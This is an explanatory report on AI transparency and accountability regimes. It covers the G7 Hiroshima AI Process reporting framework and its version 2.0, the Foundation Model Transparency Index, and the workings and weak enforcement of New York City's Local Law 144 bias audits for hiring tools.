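The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, G7 ministers endorsed the resulting package on 1 December 2023. It includes a voluntary code of conduct, which builds on the OECD AI Principles and sets out 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The table shows which sections of the 2025 questionnaire cover each action. The last column gives the nearest OECD clause, though the choice of clause is a matter of interpretation.

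| Action in the code | Sections of the questionnaire | Nearest OECD clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life | 1, 2, 6 | 1.4, 1.5 |
| 2 Find and fix weaknesses and misuse after release | 2, 4 | 1.4 |
| 3 Publish capabilities, limits and suitable uses | 3 | 1.3 |
| 4 Share information and report incidents | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 Adopt and disclose risk management policies | 3, 4 | 1.5 |
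| 6 Invest in security | 1, 2 | 1.4 |
| 7 Help users identify AI-generated content | 5, 6 | 1.3 |
| 8 Put research on safety and social risks first | 6 | None |
| 9 Develop AI for global challenges such as health and climate | 7 | 1.1 |
| 10 Develop and adopt technical standards | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | None |
| 11 Protect data quality, personal data and intellectual property | 2, 3, 4 | 1.2 |

Research and standards have no close match among the five principles because the OECD covers them in its recommendations to governments.

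The G7 then asked the OECD to develop a framework for monitoring how organisations apply the code. Twenty organisations from ten countries tried a draft questionnaire between July and September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The framework opened on 7 February 2025.

The first version, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. Most are open-ended with no page limit, and an organisation can write about one model or the whole company. No question requires a test result, so a company can describe its testing in detail without reporting how any system performed.

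### What a listing means

An organisation can take part if it is based in an OECD member country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD Recommendation. It must answer every question and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD checks that the organisation is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but it doesn't assess whether the answers are true.

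Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear under the "HAIP Brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD warns that this listing is neither an endorsement of an organisation's practices or systems nor a certification that it complies with the code.

The OECD can delist an organisation that gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its own report, but somebody else would have to discover the problem. The rule also gives companies a reason to be vague. If a vendor falsely claims that it tests every release on 1,500 summaries, a former employee could disprove it, but nobody could easily disprove a claim that the vendor "takes a risk-based approach to testing".

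### Nineteen, 20 or 25 reports

Sources give different totals for the first round, mainly because their counts date from different times. The dates in the OECD's register explain each total.

| Total | Reached on | Latest additions |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 23 April 2025 | The first set that the OECD published |
| 20 | 28 May 2025 | TELUS Digital |
| 24 | 18 November 2025 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA |
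| 25 | 29 December 2025 | Infosys |

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which announced the first set of reports, adds to the confusion because its list of 19 organisations includes Rakuten twice.

The OECD's 2025 paper on the first round of reports covers 20 organisations. It came out on 25 September 2025, before the round's other five reports appeared between October and December. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is therefore wrong to say that the paper analysed all 25.

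### What the OECD found in the first 20

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the findings of *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025).

Organisations assessed risks by combining measurements with expert judgement, and classified them broadly in line with frameworks such as the OECD Principles and the EU's AI Act. Larger technology firms concentrated on risks to society as a whole. Smaller organisations tended to concentrate on risks in their own sector, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier summary of the first 19 reports. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds at which a model needs additional safeguards.

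Many organisations reported red teaming and the use of AI tools to test other AI systems. They also described secure test environments and gradual releases.

Companies that serve consumers often published model cards or system cards, while those that sell to other businesses gave information mainly through contracts. The recruitment tool's vendor sells to businesses, so an employer may well learn more by negotiating with the vendor than by reading its public report. Companies' disclosure practices for training data were inconsistent.

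These findings describe what organisations wrote about themselves. In a press release, OECD (2025) concluded that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, but the evidence shows only that they report taking such steps. The summaries also use words such as "many" and "some" without giving numbers, so readers can't tell whether eight or 18 of the 20 organisations use red teaming. Companies that volunteer for a transparency exercise probably also have better practices than those that don't.

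Several participants said that preparing the report had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. That is plausible, since no single department could answer all 39 questions. This helps the organisation but gives outsiders no more reason to rely on the report.

### Two developers' answers

Anthropic and OpenAI answered question 1a quite differently in their reports of 15 April 2025. The question concerns how an organisation classifies risks, which largely determines what it tests for.

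| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to question 1a | Refers readers to a section of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a part of its website | Begins by explaining that OpenAI tracks several categories of risk, rates capability and the risk left after safeguards, and requires safeguards for models with "High" capability |
| Length of the whole report | 10 pages | 30 pages |

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) treats the main question on testing (1c) the same way. The question covers how the organisation tests whether a system is fit to leave development, and the answer is one sentence directing readers to another section of the Hub. Thirty-six of Anthropic's 39 answers refer to the Hub, although a few add details.

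OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a policy the company had for linking a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. This is specific enough that when OpenAI releases a model, a buyer can look for its rating and ask what safeguards came with it. Anthropic's answer gives the reader nothing to follow up without consulting other sources.

The difference in length mostly reflects how much each company copied into the form, and does not show that OpenAI tested more thoroughly or had safer models. Neither answer to 1a contains a test result or shows that the company follows its policy. Test results usually appear in system cards, and Anthropic's report also links to the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its latest model at the time.

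The pages that a report links to can also change. Anthropic updates its Hub with each model release, so a link in the 2025 report may now lead to information about later models. This helps a buyer who wants the latest information, but a researcher who wants to know what Anthropic did in April 2025 needs an archived copy. Both companies have since filed new reports, so the comparison applies only to the first round.

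### Version 2.0

The OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version has 31 numbered questions, many with tick boxes, and distinguishes between three roles. For the recruitment tool, the language model's owner is a model developer, the vendor is an application developer because it builds a product that contains a model, and the employer is a deployer.

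All three fill in the same questionnaire, but each question has a label showing which roles it suits. The question on the sources of training data is mainly for model developers, while the one on the decision to deploy a system is for everyone.

Two questions now replace the old one on testing. Question 2 lists 17 practices to tick, such as internal red teaming, red teaming by an independent third party, public benchmarks and tests in several languages. Question 2A is an open question about how the organisation decides to deploy a system, including who has the authority, what evidence and criteria they need, and what safeguards must be in place.

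Tick boxes make it much easier to see which companies report independent red teaming, but a tick, like a "yes" in AI Verify, doesn't show how thorough the work was. Question 2A is more useful to a buyer. The employer could answer, for example, that its risk committee approves thresholds before testing, and that it limited the recruitment tool to a sales pilot after the tool missed a threshold. If an answer mentions only "rigorous review", the buyer has a reason to ask for the criteria.

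Most questions also have a field where an organisation can list the tools and metrics it uses, either by naming entries from the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI or by suggesting new ones. This could help smaller companies find out what others use. But the field is only for naming metrics, so the vendor could enter "selection-rate ratio" without disclosing that the result was 0.70.

Several questions in Version 2.0 cover agents. Question 14 is about controls such as limits on what an agent may do, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring and logs. One answer option is "Not currently implemented", which lets an organisation report a gap. Other questions cover risks from agents interacting with each other, ways to interrupt an agent, and telling users when an agent is acting on their behalf.

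For the recruitment tool, the questionnaire's biggest omission is the right to challenge a decision. One tick box covers contact points for copyright holders with concerns about an output, and another question covers reports of risks and incidents from the public, but none of the 31 questions covers how someone like a rejected applicant can have a decision reviewed. This is not surprising, because the questionnaire follows the G7's code on developing advanced AI, but it means that even a full set of answers would leave out part of clause 1.3.

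### Pledges and filed reports

At the launch, OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete a report using the new version. By 30 November 2026, the register contained 35 reports dated 2026, but many came from organisations that had never made the pledge. Dividing the number of reports by the number of pledges would therefore overstate the share of organisations that kept their pledge.

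| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Organisations on the pledge list | About 55 |
| Organisations on the list with a 2026 report | About 20 |
| Organisations with a 2026 report that were not on the list | About 15 |

Only a little over a third of the organisations that pledged had a new report on the register six months later. Mistral AI, Capgemini, Zalando and Amazon were among those that didn't. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so the pledge had no fixed deadline and some of the missing reports may still arrive. Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT reported but weren't on the list of organisations that pledged.

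Of the 25 organisations from the first round, 16 had filed again. The other nine, including Amazon, SoftBank and AI21 Labs, had reports that were more than a year old. The framework's original rules require a report at least every 12 months and allow the OECD to delist organisations that miss this deadline. The announcement of version 2.0 only invites organisations to update their reports annually.

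Ten of the nineteen new organisations were French, whereas no French organisation had reported in 2025. France's G7 presidency in 2026 may well explain the increase. The newcomers include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, so the framework is now reaching organisations that mainly use AI.

The OECD planned a second analysis, based on reports it received by 1 September 2026. Its page on the framework still describes this analysis as upcoming. The register doesn't show how many reports arrived in time, because 31 of the 35 have the same publication date, 2 October.

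### Comparability, verification and incentives

The most detailed criticism comes from Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology. They read the first 24 reports, interviewed people involved and surveyed 110 people who work in or on AI. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn and mailing lists, so the survey results may not represent the field. The study is fairly critical even though Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, are donors to Brookings, and one author has since joined Amazon's cloud business.

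Its first criticism is that the reports are hard to compare. They ranged from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen described the whole company, ten mixed company policies with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Some organisations wrote as developers and others as deployers. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, also noted wide variation and attributed part of it to the unstructured form.

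The second complaint is that readers can't verify the answers. Organisations rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most didn't clearly distinguish what they already did from what they planned. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than others, because they can refer readers to documents they already control.

The third problem is weak incentives. If outsiders can't tell a well-run company from one that only writes a good report, the well-run company gains little from reporting. It may also resist a stricter format that would expose its gaps. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had submitted a report.

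Version 2.0 deals with much of the first complaint. It has roles, tick boxes and more precise open questions, all of which Bogen and colleagues had recommended in some form. It does little about the second complaint. Bogen and colleagues wanted reports to show which parts an independent auditor had checked, when, and what the auditor found, but the new questionnaire has no question about this and does not require figures.

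Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large buyers could create incentives by considering reports when they award contracts. The employer could go further by writing the vendor's most important answers into the contract as warranties, so that the vendor would be liable if they were false. This would make the vendor think harder about what it claims, although it wouldn't verify the answers.

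### The case for a voluntary system

Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) supports a common, voluntary format for companies. The business group argues that shared expectations help companies that operate in several countries. A voluntary system can also change quickly. The OECD added questions about agents 15 months after launching the framework, while the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems.

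OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* compares the framework with the voluntary arrangements behind the internet, which gradually became shared reference points. The comparison is imperfect because companies don't have the same immediate reason to comply. A computer has to follow the internet's protocols to exchange data with others, but a company can keep selling its product even if it files a vague report or none.

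Participants in the first round strongly objected to ranking the reports because they thought it could punish honesty and discourage organisations from reporting. Their objection holds if the ranking judges practices, because a company that admits to tracing only 85 percent of its decisions would rank below one that disclosed nothing. If the ranking instead measured how much each company discloses, the company that admitted the problem would rank higher.

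### Scoring companies from outside

The Foundation Model Transparency Index ranks developers by how much they disclose. The latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 developers on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14.

The index includes companies that don't submit reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their main models, and the researchers prepared reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

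| | Hiroshima framework | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|
| Who is included | Eligible organisations that volunteer | Developers that the researchers choose |
| Who writes the answers | The organisation | The company or the researchers |
| Who judges them | Nobody | The researchers |
| Main subject | How an organisation manages AI | What a developer discloses about its main model |
| Result | A text | A score out of 100 |

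Wan and colleagues found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, the computing power used in training, and what happens after a model's release. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

The fall in the average doesn't prove that companies became more secretive by that amount. The researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time. If those four averaged 20 points (an invented figure), the other nine must have averaged about 49:

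(13 × 40 − 4 × 20) / 9 ≈ 49

In that case, the change in companies would account for about half of the 18-point fall, assuming that the nine had scored close to the overall average in 2024. Tougher indicators and real reductions in disclosure would together account for the rest. The index is more reliable for comparing companies within one year, because they are all scored on the same indicators.

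A high score means a company discloses a lot, even if what it discloses is unfavourable. A developer could earn points for publishing a poor safety result.

Only five of the 13 companies in the index have filed a Hiroshima report: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Alibaba and DeepSeek are based in China, which doesn't meet any of the OECD's conditions for taking part. IBM, the most transparent of the 13 according to the index, has never filed one. A buyer therefore shouldn't treat a company's absence from the OECD's register as a sign of secrecy.

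For the recruitment tool, the index may help the employer with only one of its suppliers, the owner of the language model. The vendor is too small and specialised to appear in the index. But it can file a Hiroshima report, and before signing, the employer could ask it to file one that answers question 2A in full.

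## What happened when New York City required bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tools. The city council passed it in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The law takes its categories and main calculation from US rules on employment discrimination and does not derive from the OECD Principles. It is still a good test of how to get from principle to evidence, because it turned fairness and transparency into a metric, an independent audit and a public notice, and researchers have studied how each step worked.

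### What the law requires

The table summarises New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) and the rules that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) adopted in 2023 to carry it out.

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | Software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, classify, rank or recommend people, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion |
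| Data | Records of the tool's past use, or test data if there are too few records |
| Metric | Impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two |
| Auditor | Nobody who helped to build, distribute or use the tool, or who works for or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor |
| Publication | The audit's date and data source, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios, the number of people whose group is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool |
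| Notice | At least ten business days before use, the fact that the employer uses the tool and the qualifications and characteristics it assesses |
| Penalty | Up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, with each day of use counted separately |

The impact ratio is another name for the selection-rate ratio. It divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

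The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law doesn't require any specific action in response to audit results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. DCWP doesn't approve auditors. The notice has to explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

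The audits also cover only sex, race and ethnicity. An audit of the hypothetical recruitment tool could therefore meet every requirement without examining how the classifier scores older or disabled applicants.

### Employers decide whether they are covered

Under the rules, a tool "substantially" assists a decision in three situations: the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. All three depend on how the employer uses the tool, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit.

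The recruitment tool's classifier largely determines which of 20,000 applications a recruiter will read, so its score probably outweighs everything else at that stage. But the employer could say that its recruiters give more weight to the CV itself and conclude that the law doesn't apply. The law firm Fisher Phillips says the law doesn't cover employers as long as human managers play the predominant role.

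For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, most of whom carried out these audits or related work. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a weaker definition. In public comments on the rules, civil society groups had warned that the "substantially assist" test would let employers declare themselves exempt.

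### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find employers' audit reports and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

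| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Most employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

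The students found no audit report for 95 percent of employers, but that doesn't mean all of those employers broke the law. An employer without a visible report may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it chose not to publish, or may have put the documents where the students couldn't find them. Some of these would be violations and others wouldn't. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell which applies.

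The compliance rate depends on how many employers used tools covered by the law, which is unknown. If 5 percent of the 391 employers did, about 20 needed an audit and 18 of them, or 90 percent, published one. If half did, the rate was 9 percent. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Wright and colleagues recommend defining the scope by what a tool does. Any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data would then need an audit, regardless of how the employer describes its use. This definition would remove most of the uncertainty, but it would also cover tools with very little influence on hiring.

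### Weak data behind the audits

Employers have to obtain the audit, but their vendors usually hold the data. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors were reluctant to release it and that non-disclosure agreements restricted access. One auditor said that, with so little guidance on sampling, someone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows that gave "stellar results". Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also note that the rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

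DCWP prohibits guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said that some auditors still inferred them from names. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women because half the US population is. If it made the same assumption about the people the tool selected, the impact ratio would be 1 no matter whom the tool selected.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the results, covers 44 reports, containing 116 audits, that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024. Sixteen percent of the reports used test data. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results can't show how the real tool treats anyone. Most of the other reports used records of the tool's past use, but the rules let several employers pool their records. Readers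 often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that published the report.

Missing data was an even more common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

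s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all. The upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

In an invented example from the city's rules, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 percent) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 percent), so the impact ratio is 0.84. Another 250 people have no recorded sex or race. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 170/640 (none of the 250 selected) or as high as 420/640 (all selected). The impact ratio could then be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27 if the white rate stays the same.

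These are extreme cases, since the unknown applicants are very unlikely to all belong to one group. Under that assumption, 70 percent of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 percent when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. Even so, a reported ratio of 0.84 is unreliable when many records are incomplete.

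### A metric that ignores the real cut-off

Using the median makes audits of scoring tools easier to standardise, but few employers interview half their applicants. The recruitment tool's test sample had 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B. Suppose that 312 from group A and 188 from group B score above the median. The rates are then 52 and 47 percent, and the impact ratio is 0.90. At the cutoff the employer uses for its shortlist, the rates are 30 and 21 percent, and the ratio is 0.70. The employer could comply with the rules by publishing only the 0.90, though an auditor may add the second figure. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring gaps at every point in the range of scores.

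Small groups cause a different difficulty, because selecting one more person can move a ratio from below 0.8 to above it. In the city's example, the tool selects women almost as often as men (a ratio of 0.98), and no racial or ethnic group has a ratio below 0.84. In the table that combines sex with race and ethnicity, one ratio is below 0.8. Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio of 0.79, with seven out of 17 selected. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90.

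The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as these 17 women do. The auditor still has to publish the group's size and selection rate and justify the omission. The exemption is defensible because a ratio based on 17 people is very imprecise. But Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted 20 percent of ratios under this exemption, mostly for Indigenous groups, so people in the groups with the least data learn the least from the audits.

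### Why bad results may stay private

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. These results are closer than they look, because a full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations. If each ratio independently had a nine in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42 percent of audits would contain at least one (1 − (377/386)^23).

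Published ratios may be better than those of hiring tools in general. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. One employer took down its report before the Cornell search began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

The law gives employers a reason not to publish an audit. It has no pass mark, but publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. The fines for using a tool without publishing an audit reach at most about $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500). Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer's lawyers might reasonably advise against publishing.

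Even published reports were hard to use. The students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages in unsuccessful searches. Some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires annual audits of tools still in use. Both groups of researchers recommend a central public archive, which would also make it harder for an employer to withdraw a bad result unnoticed.

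### One problem or 17

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

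The 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells these audits. Nobody has confirmed that all 17 were violations, but the gap between the two teams' findings is good evidence that the city's checks were superficial, because both teams looked at the same companies. DCWP had also made little use of its own investigation procedures or the city's technology experts.

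All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The review therefore could not have found the more serious violation of using a covered tool and publishing no audit.

For those cases, DCWP relied mainly on complaints. But an applicant who receives no notice may not know there is a reason to complain, and complaints could easily fail to reach the agency. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The city replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but an agency that misses most complaints and rarely looks for violations would have very little evidence either way.

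### What the city has changed since

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology experts, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The promised changes should improve how DCWP handles the cases that reach it, but they do much less about employers that disclose nothing.

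*Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under its commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. However, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the AI rule DCWP proposed in October 2026 concerns customer service chatbots. It is unclear whether the new resources have led to more cases under Local Law 144.

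Fisher Phillips describes state bills that would close the loophole for tools that don't play the predominant role in a decision, and would let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. Allowing lawsuits would make enforcement less dependent on one city department, although applicants would still need to find out that a tool had assessed them.

### The case for the law

Most of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed liked the law's aim but thought it worked badly. One compared the law to the first pancake of a batch, which usually turns out badly, and argued that "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better". Some said that audits had prompted clients to document their AI systems, improve their data and discuss who should have a say in how the company uses AI. These auditors sell audits, so they have a reason to see benefits, but their accounts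 are specific and plausible.

Wright and colleagues similarly expect the law to have the most effect by forcing employers to measure outcomes and consider whether they need the tools at all. One company told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City.

The law also gave employers, auditors and critics shared terms, so they can now argue about an impact ratio for a named group instead of a general claim to be fair. Because the rules require reports to include the number of applicants whose group is unknown, Gerchick and colleagues could calculate how far missing data might change the results. They could not have done this with a voluntary report that contained only percentages.

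The published audits can't show whether applicants now face less discrimination. They cover an unknown share of the tools in use, and employers don't have to publish the same ratios for decisions that people make without a tool.
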